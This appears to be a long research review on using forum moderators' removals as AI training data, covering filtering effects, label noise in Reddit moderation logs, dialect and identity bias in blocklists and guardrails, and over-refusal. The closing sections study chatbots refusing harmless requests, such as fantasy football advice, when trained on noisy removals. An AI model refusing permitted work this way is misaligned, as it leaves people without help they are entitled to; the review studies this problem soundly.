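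The explanation may also account for the trouble with dropping whole documents. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Many of the medical words scattered through the other documents survive document filtering, so medicine never becomes completely unfamiliar, and the model has less basis for recognising it.

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which offers another way to reconcile the results. They suggest that a model may need to have read harmful text only for resisting propensities, which would explain why Maini and colleagues' model did worse when trained on just the safest documents. But this explanation can conflict with Rathi and Radford's. For example, a hateful slogan written in an obscure code expresses a propensity, but because its vocabulary is rare, Rathi and Radford's explanation implies that a filtered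 model could at least notice that the slogan was strange.

Noticing that something is unfamiliar is of limited use to a moderator, because a new slur that should be removed may be no more unfamiliar than the name of a new video game.

If insults consist of familiar words, a model might also write them without having read any. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes a parallel in image models. A safety filter had flagged none of their training images, but they still produced some unsafe pictures, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model can also generalise from safe text to unsafe behaviour. The researchers used an artificial setting with its own definition of harm, removing text that told the reader how to cause harm and keeping text that only described what a compound does. A developer who filters out abuse should therefore still teach the model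 to recognise and refuse it.

A developer can keep harmful text in the training data and still make the model less likely to write more like it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that disabling the parts of a model most involved in producing harmful answers greatly reduced the number it gave, but the model could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. So recognising harm and producing it seem to be partly separate in a trained model. These models had presumably read plenty of harmful text, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to recognise harm without it. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also brought most of the harmful answers back.

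### How much recognition a developer would lose

Most removed comments, including spam and off-topic posts, use ordinary words. Leaving them out of pretraining therefore won't make rule-breaking unfamiliar to a model in the way that removing medical tokens made medicine unfamiliar, and developers shouldn't expect it to improve refusals as Rathi and Radford's filtering did.

They also have little reason to fear the loss of recognition that Longpre and colleagues found, because removed comments are a small part of the offensive text on a forum. As a rough estimate based on figures from Ye and colleagues, moderators remove about 18 of every 1,000 comments, including 5 offensive ones, and keep about 196 other offensive comments. Leaving out the removed comments would exclude about 5 of 201 offensive comments, or 2.5%. The removed ones may well be the worst, but the model would still read many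 insults.

Some kinds of text, such as a new scam or a slur that moderators remove on sight, may appear almost entirely in removed comments. The argument about rare concepts is stronger here, since excluding those comments could leave a model with hardly any examples. A developer could add examples in post-training, where a labelled set can be small. The strictly filtered models in Longpre and colleagues' experiment learned to recognise most toxic text this way, though they did worst on the hate speech designed to fool classifiers.

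Adding examples of good behaviour may help more than either keeping or dropping bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well improved a model's own behaviour more than filtering out discussion of AI systems behaving badly. The paper presents this as support for Li and colleagues, but adding good examples isn't the same as keeping bad ones. It also says that developers may still need to filter out especially harmful examples. On a forum, good examples might be threads in which someone answers an insult calmly or a moderator explains a removal.

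Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest another option for such threads, called loss masking. They trained some of their models on text that still contained the medical tokens, but did not train them to predict those tokens. These models could use the medical words to understand what came next without learning to write them. They refused slightly fewer health questions than the model trained on everything, and they did not start refusing general requests.

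A developer could treat removed comments the same way, so that the model reads the insult but learns to predict only the calm reply or the moderator's explanation. It would probably still learn something about how to write insults, since masking medical tokens suppressed medical ability less durably than replacing them did. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text, the model trained with masking recovered after about a quarter as much text as the one trained with placeholders.

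## How reliable a removal is as a label

A developer who drops removed comments, tags them or uses them to teach norms relies on moderators to have removed the right ones. But moderators sometimes reverse each other, and bots remove many comments that no person checks. Researchers call such errors and inconsistencies label noise, and a model trained on noisy labels may learn the mistakes along with the norms.

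### How often moderators overrule each other

The most detailed evidence comes from the 24 subreddits whose public logs Alipour and colleagues studied. They kept only removals and approvals, and excluded actions after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in case language models had changed how people moderate. That left about 4.3 million actions on 3.7 million comments over five years. Bots took 44% of the actions. The researchers identified them by usernames containing words such as "bot" or "auto". The sample includes subreddits such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, which may see more disagreement than forums on less contentious topics, so the rates may not hold for Reddit as a whole.

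Disputed cases, where moderators took opposite actions on the same comment, accounted for 13.5% of all actions. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one case in seven. But if the figure is literally a share of actions, at most about 289,000 comments, or 8% of the total, could have been disputed, because each disputed comment has at least two actions.

The paper also gives two very different figures for the part that bots play:

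- **46%** is the share of disputed actions that belong to cases with at least one bot.
- **87%** is the share of disputed cases in which a bot acted first and a human acted last.

One figure is based on actions and the other on cases, but that difference hardly explains the gap. Both could be right only if disputes between humans averaged at least 27 actions each, which is hard to believe. The paper doesn't reconcile them, so it's safer to say only that bots are involved in a large share of disputes.

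In these disputes, bots that acted first removed the comment 95% of the time, while humans who acted first approved it 69% of the time. In 93% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a human, the bot removed the comment and a human then approved it. Most of these look like routine corrections rather than arguments about what a community should allow.

This doesn't mean bots are usually wrong. Even if bots took every action in the disputed cases that involved them, those actions would be only about 14% of everything the bots did. Nobody reversed the rest, though in many cases that may be because nobody checked them.

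### Which removals moderators dispute

To see what moderators disagree about, Alipour and colleagues sorted the minority of comments that came with a usable reason into categories. They left out comments that were logged only because of a whole-thread review.

Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading (users arriving from another subreddit to disrupt a discussion) were also more common among disputed cases. All of these depend on what the writer meant. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting, where violations such as an overlong title are clear-cut, and they seldom reversed spam removals.

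Many disputes started when a filter matched a keyword. In one case, a user who called himself a "fellow europoor" joked about keeping his body fat until spring. AutoModerator removed the comment because "europoor" was on a list meant to catch racism, and a human later reversed the decision. In gaming subreddits such as r/KotakuInAction, moderators disputed 61% of the cases about content rules, and Alipour and colleagues again suspect that crude keyword filters were the cause.

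In some political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for containing "idiot" or "insane", including one by a user who was only calling himself an idiot. Human moderators rarely reversed these removals. A developer who keeps only undisputed removals will therefore still keep some obvious errors, probably more from communities where nobody checks the bot.

### How much the text reveals

Alipour and colleagues also measured how far a comment's text helps to predict the final decision. They used a balanced sample of 24,000 cases, with equal numbers of removals and approvals and equal numbers of disputed and undisputed cases. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on four-fifths of the sample at a time and tested it on the rest. Each comment then got a score called pointwise V-information:

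score = log₂ p(decision | text) − log₂ p(decision)

The first term uses the probability that the classifier gives to the actual decision after reading the comment. The second uses the probability it gives without reading the comment, which is 50% in a balanced sample. The maximum score, 1, means that the classifier is certain of the actual decision after reading the comment. A score of 0 means that reading the comment doesn't change the probability, and a negative score means that reading it lowers the probability. The table shows three of the paper's examples, with probabilities calculated from the scores.

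| Comment | Final decision | Probability given to that decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abusive rant containing a slur | Removed | 94% | 0.91 |
| A remark that something "was a good experiment" | Removed | 7% | −2.89 |
| A rhyme saying that a woman will be hanged | Approved | 7% | −2.74 |

Disputes between humans and undisputed cases involving a bot were both harder to predict from the text than undisputed human decisions. For the bot cases, this is perhaps because bots often act on things the comment doesn't show, such as the age of the account. Alipour and colleagues tried to exclude such removals, but only by rules of thumb. Disputes involving a bot were slightly easier to predict than undisputed human decisions. This makes sense if the bot had matched a harmless word, since the rest of the comment would show that it was fine.

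They then asked six language models to approve or remove the same comments, given the subreddit's name, description and rules. The table shows three of the models. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals, and guessing would score about 0.5 if both were equally common.

| Type of case | Llama 70B | Gemini Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
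| Disputed, bot involved | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Undisputed, bot involved | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputes between humans are intrinsically hard and that better models may not help much. Such disputes may plausibly be hard, but the experiment can't separate a hard decision from missing information. The models were given only the comment, while moderators could read the whole conversation. The models did poorly even on undisputed human decisions, scoring 0.61, though moderators apparently found those cases easy. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive, and none were trained on the community's past decisions.

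### Second opinions

A log records a disagreement only if a second moderator reviewed the comment and acted. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) note in *Venire* that most comments in moderation logs have a single decision. One moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum, told them that other moderators are very rarely aware of a colleague's decision. Another said their team tries to support each other's decisions even when they might disagree. Unrecorded disagreements are probably more common than open disputes.

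To measure how often moderators disagree, researchers have to show the same comment to several of them. *Venire* cites two earlier studies that did this, each using comments from a large discussion subreddit. Moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in one study and 13% of 134 in the other. For the study with the higher rate, *Venire* also gives a kappa of 0.46, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That implies the moderators would have agreed on about 57% of comments by chance, so much of their 77% agreement could be due to chance.

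The moderators' answers differed even more from the actual decisions on the comments, by 28% in one study and 26% in the other. When the two differ, the original decision may have been the better one, because a moderator in a study may know less about the user or be applying a newer version of a rule. These figures therefore don't show that a quarter of real decisions are wrong.

*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* reports an audit in which removals looked much more reliable. One of the researchers checked 48 removed posts and comments from throwaway accounts, which people create for temporary use, against Reddit's policy and the subreddit's rules. All 48 broke a rule, as did another 48 removed from ordinary accounts in the same subreddits. None of the 96 posts and comments that moderators had kept broke a rule. Two research assistants agreed with every judgement.

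Finding no mistakes in 96 removals is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, still far below 13%. The difference more likely comes from what the reviewers were asked. The paper doesn't describe hiding the outcomes from them, and someone who knows that a comment was removed can often find a rule that fits. A reviewer who didn't know that "White people problems" had been removed, for example, might well have left it up. The audit is decent evidence that most removals have some basis in the rules, but it can't show that another moderator would have made the same decision.

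Moderators can also agree with each other but disagree with their community. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023), the source of the 13% figure, also surveyed the forum's users. Support for the rules was high, but the correlation between users' opinions and moderators' decisions was only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. It was only slightly higher when users tried to predict what moderators would do. A removal is therefore better evidence of what moderators enforce than of what members want.

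Comments that stay up are noisy examples too. Ye and colleagues ran two classifiers, one for offensive language and one trained on removals, on 1,000 removed and 1,000 kept comments. Both flagged 43 of the kept comments, most of which were highly offensive, including one that called someone a moron. Ye and colleagues suspect moderator bias, but moderators may never have seen those comments.

### Error, local standards and missing context

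Suppose a dataset contains the comment "Nice try" twice, once labeled as removed and once as kept. If the two copies come from different communities, both decisions may be right. If they come from different threads in one community, one may have been a reply to an obvious scam and the other to someone grieving. If they come from the same conversation, one decision is probably a mistake. A training program given only the comment's text can't distinguish these cases.

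**Errors** are decisions that a community's own moderators would reverse if they looked again, such as the removal of the "europoor" joke. Later actions in the log correct some of them. In 11,587 pairs of opposite actions by two humans, Alipour and colleagues found that the person who acted second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. They take this as a sign that experts correct beginners. The second decision is the one the community ended up with, but 51 days is weak evidence that it was wiser, since many moderators serve for years.

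Communities can have different moderation standards without any of them being wrong. In Ye and colleagues' data, removal rates ranged from zero in some subreddits to 21.7% in another. Alipour and colleagues found that how often Llama 70B agreed with human moderators in disputed cases also varied by community, typically from 46% to 60% after adjusting for other factors.

Related communities may be similar enough to share labels. When Ye and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on r/judaism and r/islam together, its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.62 for r/judaism alone. Combining r/feminism with r/lgbt also helped a little, but adding r/racism made the result slightly worse. The test comments changed with each grouping and a second classifier gave erratic results, so this is only weak evidence that developers should pool removals selectively.

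**Missing context** makes a sound decision look arbitrary. Neither classifier flagged 477 of the 1,000 removed comments in Ye and colleagues' sample. One of these compared the sales of two games consoles. It may have been off-topic, or one of a string of posts by someone who had ignored several warnings, but readers can't tell from the text alone. Alipour and colleagues cite earlier research in which moderators applied different standards depending on a user's history and apparent intent.

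Some disagreements have none of these causes. One moderator who tried Venire, Koshy and colleagues' review tool, couldn't decide whether calling someone a Marxist was an insult, since some people would accept the description and others would resent it. More context might not settle the question, and there may be no single correct label.

### What wrong labels do to filtering

Rathi and Radford measured the cost of wrong labels when they filtered medical text. They didn't use moderation data, but their test is useful because they could control the amount of error. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They flipped some of its labels at random, from medical to non-medical or the reverse, and then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. If they flipped a share *r* of the labels, the total error became

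error = 1 − 0.89(1 − r) − 0.11r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping 5% of the labels, for example, raises the error from 11% to about 15%.

Small increases like this made filtering much less effective at suppressing medical ability, but further increases mattered less and less. This is probably because the model learns from whatever the filter misses. If the share of medical text that gets through rises from 1% to 5%, the model sees five times as much of it, whereas a rise from 30% to 34% hardly changes the amount.

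Rathi and Radford found that a developer can compensate for unreliable labels by lowering the filter's threshold, because a large enough model can still learn enough from the remaining text. But lower thresholds made the models worse in every area.

They also tested whether a classifier can overcome bad labels by itself. They trained weak classifiers, used them to label new text, and trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier outperformed its weak teacher when the labels applied to individual tokens, but did worse when they applied to whole documents. A moderator's decision applies to a whole comment, so a developer shouldn't count on a classifier trained on removals to average out moderators' mistakes.

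A removal labels a whole comment, but a developer could still use removals to train a classifier that scores individual words. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. This might work for slurs, but an off-topic comment usually has no single word that makes it so.

The mistakes in moderation logs are also less random than the ones in this test. A keyword filter, like the models that flagged every mention of a "mod", makes the same mistake every time, so more data won't correct it. The same is true of any bias against how a particular group writes.

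### Cleaning a set of removals

A developer can't recover everything a moderator knew, but the logs allow some useful repairs.

1. **Use the final decision.** If a human restored a comment, count it as kept. This requires waiting, because a copy of the forum made an hour after posting will miss many reversals.
2. **Drop whole-thread removals.** They say something about the thread, but very little about each comment in it.
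3. **Drop removals that only a bot made,** or keep them in a separate set.
4. **Keep the community, the rule and the conversation** with each comment. Rules should be in the wording that applied at the time. Ye and colleagues found that moderators edited fewer than 0.93% of rules per week, often just to fix punctuation, but that could still mean up to 48 edits a year for every 100 rules.
5. **Record disagreement.** If one moderator approved a comment and two removed it, store all three decisions.

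The numbers in this example are invented. A developer starts with 1,000 comments that a moderator or bot removed at least once. Suppose a careful panel that can read the full conversations could tell which ones broke a rule.

| What happened to the comment | Comments | Really broke a rule | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human restored it | 70 | 5 | Counts it as kept |
| It came down with its whole thread | 300 | 30 | Drops it |
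| Only a bot acted | 380 | 300 | Drops it |
| A human removed it and nobody objected | 225 | 205 | Keeps it |
| It stayed down after a dispute | 25 | 15 | Keeps it, marked as disputed |

At the start, only 555 of the 1,000 labels are right. The next table shows what is left after each step.

| Removals left in the set | Number | Share that really broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 56% |
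| After using final decisions | 930 | 59% |
| After dropping whole-thread removals | 630 | 83% |
| After dropping bot-only removals | 250 | 88% |

Dropping the whole-thread removals helps most here and loses only 30 real violations. Dropping the bot-only removals is harder to justify, since it discards 300 real violations to gain about five percentage points. On Reddit it would probably discard a larger share of the data, because automated systems make more than two-thirds of moderator removals. A compromise would be to keep the bots' removals for spam and formatting, which people seldom dispute, and check a sample of the others by hand.

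The 70 restored comments belong in the training set as examples of acceptable text because they include exceptions that a keyword list lacks.

How strictly to filter the removals depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to keep abuse out of pretraining may prefer the set of 630, since losing some good comments does little harm and Rathi and Radford's results support catching more abuse. The smaller, cleaner set seems better for teaching a model what a community accepts, if 250 examples from that community are enough. If they aren't, the developer could add removals from similar communities, each labelled with its community's name.

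Disagreement is harder to record when each comment has only one decision. Koshy and colleagues designed Venire to predict it, though their aim was to help moderators, not to clean training data. Venire learns from past decisions how each moderator tends to act, predicts how every member of the team would vote on a new comment, and suggests a panel review if they are likely to split. If a share *p* of the team would remove the comment, two moderators picked at random would disagree with a probability of about 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when nine out of ten would remove it and 50% when the team is evenly divided.

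The predictions aren't yet good enough to replace real second opinions. Koshy and colleagues asked paid volunteers to apply r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, then tested whether the model could tell which comments they would disagree about. The model was right 62% of the time, about as often as the volunteers. But always predicting broad agreement would have been right about 61% of the time, based on the model's published precision and recall.

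The model was more useful for choosing which comments people should review. In a simulation, Koshy and colleagues gave each comment one initial decision, then sent some comments to a panel, starting with those where that decision differed most from the majority decision the model predicted. A second person then voted, and a third broke any tie. Reviewing about 60% of the comments this way made decisions almost as consistent as reviewing all of them. On a much larger set of toxicity ratings, a little over 30% was enough.

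A developer could apply the same procedure to a few hundred removals before training on the rest. The reviewers should be moderators from the community concerned, and they should see the thread and the rule but not the original decision.

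## Whose writing is lost when removed text is excluded

Keyword lists and classifiers make more mistakes with the writing of some groups, including speakers of minority dialects, gay and transgender people, and people describing abuse they have suffered. Excluding removed text therefore loses a larger share of these groups' writing than it would if mistakes were random.

Many Black Americans speak African American English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary. People who don't know it may mistake a friendly remark for a hostile one, and a classifier trained on their judgements learns to make the same error. Colorlines, a US news site, reported on Cornell researchers who trained classifiers on five sets of tweets that people had labelled for abusive language. In some cases, the classifiers flagged tweets thought to be by Black users more than twice as often as those thought to be by white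 users.

Filtering by single words can also remove writing that isn't abusive. Some groups have reclaimed slurs and use them among themselves, but a word list flags a slur no matter who uses it. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) describes this kind of problem for gender-queer writers. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in so many insults that a classifier may treat them as signs of abuse. People who report abuse tend to quote it, so their accounts contain the same slurs as the attacks.

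### What a blocklist removed from C4

The makers of C4, the web collection used in several of the filtering experiments, dropped every page that contained any word on a list originally compiled to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this filter to see what it had removed.

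The blocklist dropped under 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The dropped pages were on average more than three times as long as the others, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Only 31% of the dropped pages that Dodge and colleagues sampled were in mainly sexual groups. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers also read some of the dropped pages, and judged 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual.

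The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets identified the dialects and may have mistaken some slangy or sexual web pages for African American English, so the true gap could be smaller.

Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 came from the web crawl, the earlier cleaning steps or the way the program identified dialects, not from the blocklist. The dialect accounts for 0.07% of C4's documents, and the removal rate implies that its share was only about 0.11% before the blocklist.

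Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on newer web pages and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. The list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective, the toxicity classifier, removed 0.11% to 0.13% of mentions for every group. Quality filters removed far more, and they removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women. One removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women.

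### What the models lose

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured how four methods of reducing toxicity affected GPT-2. None of the methods filtered the pretraining data. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its writing during generation, and one chose the least toxic of ten outputs.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is exp(average loss per token). A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. For African American English, Xu and colleagues used tweets paired with White-aligned versions of the same text, so a difference in subject can't explain any gap in perplexity.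 GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions before any treatment, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of the other steering method.

Human raters noticed a difference too. When a prompt was in African American English, the treated models were more likely to change the subject.

Welbl and colleagues tested the effect of removing text more directly, by filtering the pretraining data itself. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering out toxic documents raised both losses, but more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The unfiltered model already had about twice the perplexity on African American English tweets as on White-aligned ones,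 and filtering made predictions worse by a larger amount for the African American English tweets.

Loss can also hide a bias. Welbl and colleagues show that if a checker accepts at least a share ε of a model's drafts, checking the output can raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

−ln(ε) / n

With an acceptance rate of 1% and a text of 100 tokens, that is only 0.046. A checker could reject almost every passage about actresses and barely change the loss. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't rule bias out.

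### Whose posts platforms remove

All of this concerns classifiers and word lists. It is harder to find out whether moderators' own removals affect some groups more than others, because outsiders can see little of the process, as *(In)visible moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022) points out. Researchers have mostly had to ask users instead.

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, 2021) asked 909 US adults whether a social media site had taken down any of their content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender people, 46% said yes, compared with 26% of cisgender people. The figure was 34% for conservatives and 25% for political moderates. Black and white respondents didn't differ significantly on this question, but 16% of Black respondents had lost an account, compared with 10% of white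 respondents.

In a second survey, people reported what they had lost. Of 66 transgender respondents, 14 described posts that a site had removed as "adult" although the posts seemed to follow its rules, including educational material about surgery. Of 70 conservatives, 14 had lost posts containing clear misinformation, much of it about Covid-19. Of 100 Black respondents, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice. Groups with similar removal rates can therefore lose very different kinds of posts. The researchers, who say they are all politically liberal, had to judge the posts from respondents' descriptions, and they didn't adjust for how much each person posts. Few of the removals were on Reddit.

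Even with a large difference in removal rates, a group would lose little of its writing overall. If moderators removed one group's comments at three times the 1.8% rate that Ye and colleagues measured, a developer who excluded all removals would still have almost 95% of that group's comments. By comparison, the C4 blocklist left 58% of pages in African American English. I worry more about narrow subjects. If moderators or bots remove most posts about recovering from gender surgery, excluding those posts could leave a model with very little first-hand writing on the subject.

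### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for training data and three guardrails (models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm) on more than 300,000 sentences from about 100,000 web pages. At least one filter flagged 72,659 of the sentences.

The systems often disagreed. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 between two of the guardrails, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between those two and Meta's Llama Guard. Of the sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail rated between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Most of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences were for privacy or intellectual property, which the filters weren't built to detect.

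The table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned a group. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged almost nothing.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
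| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the systems flag marginalised groups too often. Their figures for transgender people and women support this for the guardrails and C4's list of sexual words, but not for the other filters.

The percentages are also easy to misread, because they cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged. Suppose C4's list flags 50 of every 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the other filters flag another 50 about the first group and 10 about the second. The list's rate in this table would be 50% for the first group and 83% for the second, even though it flagged the same share of sentences about each. The gap between women and men is probably real, since Stranisci and Hardmeier found one in the same direction without this restriction, but the gap for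 transgender people has less support.

The most extreme result is for Central America. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned the region, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. The paper doesn't explain this. Because the first two rates are so close to 100%, I suspect that many of the sentences are near-copies of the same sexual advert. If so, the rates would be weak evidence of how the systems treat Central Americans in general.

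Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so these figures don't measure how often the systems are wrong in general. The students disagreed with each other on 15% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46.

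Their reasons are more informative. The researchers asked what harm could follow from keeping each sentence and from removing it, then grouped the answers.

| Subject | Harm from keeping it | Sentences | Harm from removing it | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers less visible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Loses representation of a group | 37 |
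| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Loses practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech or discrimination | 14 | Loses first-person testimony | 16 |

Some of the filters' mistakes look clear. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine a wart, which a student wanted to keep for people with warts. All three guardrails flagged a partisan complaint about asylum and voter registration, which a student would have kept as a political view. No filter flagged an advert for cannabis sweets, though a student saw it as an invitation to use the drug.

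Other decisions may depend little on the text. The students marked an advert for webcam performers for removal because it objectified sex workers, but marked a similar advert for call girls in Hyderabad as one to keep because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. One student objected to an escort's advert on racial grounds, although the quoted sentence doesn't mention race.

### When keeping the text hurts the same people

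Some text about minorities attacks them, and a model trained on slurs and racist jokes may repeat them to the people they target. Keeping everything that mentions a minority therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will serve that minority well. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* found that removing toxic sentences made a small model less biased.

Welbl and colleagues have direct evidence that filtering can help speakers of African American English. Human raters scored their models' continuations of tweets in the dialect, from 0 for harmless to 1 for toxic. The average fell from 0.11 for the unfiltered model to 0.02 for the most strictly filtered one. For White-aligned tweets, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Filtering seemed to help speakers of both dialects, though with only 100 samples in each setting, the difference between them could be chance. The same filter made the model worse at predicting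 African American English, so speakers of the dialect might get less toxic answers from a model that handles their dialect less well.

Filtering out rude words still leaves much prejudice in the text. Dodge and colleagues gave 294,000 questions about ethnic groups to a model pretrained on data that included C4, which had been filtered with a blocklist. One question was whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver, with no information about how either drove. The model tended to link Jewish people with good traits and Arab people with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This doesn't prove that the text caused the model's bias, but a blocklist could hardly have removed the difference, because the words involved are ordinary.

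Some writers also avoid rude words on purpose. VentureBeat's *To truly target hate speech moderation must extend beyond civility* (2022), by a University of Michigan researcher, reports that white supremacists tend to avoid profanity, and that automated systems that associate hate with vulgar language miss most of their writing. A blocklist can therefore remove a victim's account of an attack while keeping a politely worded defense of the attack.

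### Do labels avoid the loss?

Keeping the text with a label lets the model learn from it, but may not prevent bias. Xu and colleagues expected models trained with labels to show the same kind of bias as the ones they tested, though they didn't run that experiment. A calculation suggests they were right about what such a model writes.

If a developer had 10,000 web pages, 200 of them in African American English, and tagged each group "good" at the rate at which the C4 blocklist kept its pages, 116 of the dialect pages and about 9,192 of the others would get the tag. The dialect would make up 2% of all the pages but only 1.2% of those tagged "good". A model that writes under that tag should therefore use the dialect about 1.2% of the time, just as it would if the developer had dropped the other pages.

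The labelled model has still learned from all 200 pages, so it should understand the dialect better than a filtered model would. For reclaimed slurs, understanding the words without using them may be the right result. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model has no identity of its own and generally shouldn't use such words, even where members of a group safely can. But it still needs to understand people who use them.

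A label can also cause new harm if the developer uses it as a warning, as Maini and colleagues did with their tag. If the tag were applied at the blocklist's rates, a page in African American English would be almost seven times as likely to carry it as a page in White-aligned English, so a search that avoids the tag would also steer away from the dialect.

Moderators' decisions might make better labels than toxicity scores if each decision is stored with the name of the community it came from. Moderators of a forum for gay men can tell a joke between regulars from an attack by a visitor, and the jokes they leave up are examples of acceptable use that a toxicity filter might discard. This works only if the moderators know the community well and don't leave the decision to a keyword list.

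Developers can also check for uneven effects before training by running the filter or labelling rule on harmless text from different groups and comparing how much of each group's text it flags. Stranisci and Hardmeier call Dolma's makers a notable exception because they tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish these rates with every word list and to ask people in the affected groups what counts as a loss.

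## Effects on over-refusal and calibration

Training on removed text, or on labels made from it, could make a chatbot decline harmless requests (over-refusal). It could also worsen the model's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted outcomes occur. A model can have one problem without the other. For example, it might correctly estimate a 5% chance that a question is malicious, but refuse to answer because the developer set the model to refuse anything above 2%.

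### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The tests of over-refusal used models whose developers labelled text with harmfulness classifiers, not with moderators' decisions. Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 requests from PHTest, which are harmless but concern controversial or harmful-sounding subjects. GPT-4o-mini sorted the responses into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals, and both kinds of refusal counted as over-refusal.

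The paper's results section reports no loss of helpfulness from the safety training, but its introduction mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal". The paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The test used only 300 requests. If two models each refuse about 10% of harmless requests, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about five percentage points, so the test is decent evidence against a large increase in over-refusal but not against a modest one.

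Sam and colleagues used ordinary requests from the Alpaca collection, an easier test because few of them sound harmful. With ordinary generation, models that received the safety material from the start, or after 20% of training, complied slightly more often. With Safe Beam Search, which drops continuations likely to lead to the warning tag, starting early slightly raised refusals, but a larger share of the answers these models gave were helpful.

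Sam and colleagues suggest that early training tied the tag more closely to text that really is unsafe, so the search dropped the continuations it should have. They call this better calibration but didn't measure it. The models may also have just refused requests they would otherwise have answered badly. Suppose a model gives 80 helpful answers, 15 unhelpful ones and 5 refusals. If 5 of the unhelpful answers become refusals, the helpful share of its answers rises from 84% to 89%, although the model still gives 80 helpful answers.

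Moderators' removals could cause more over-refusal than these classifier labels did, because so many removed posts are harmless. For example, moderators of r/fantasyfootball remove standalone threads about a user's own team. A developer who used those removals as examples of requests to refuse might produce a chatbot that refuses to give advice about fantasy football teams, such as which quarterback to start.

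### Balancing refusals with harmless examples

Cohere reports that much of its safety data shows refusal as the right response, so the model could come to rely on refusing. Cohere balances this data with two kinds of requests that the model should answer. Some ask for information about a sensitive subject, such as statistics on violence. Others are harmless but share vocabulary and structure with unsafe requests.

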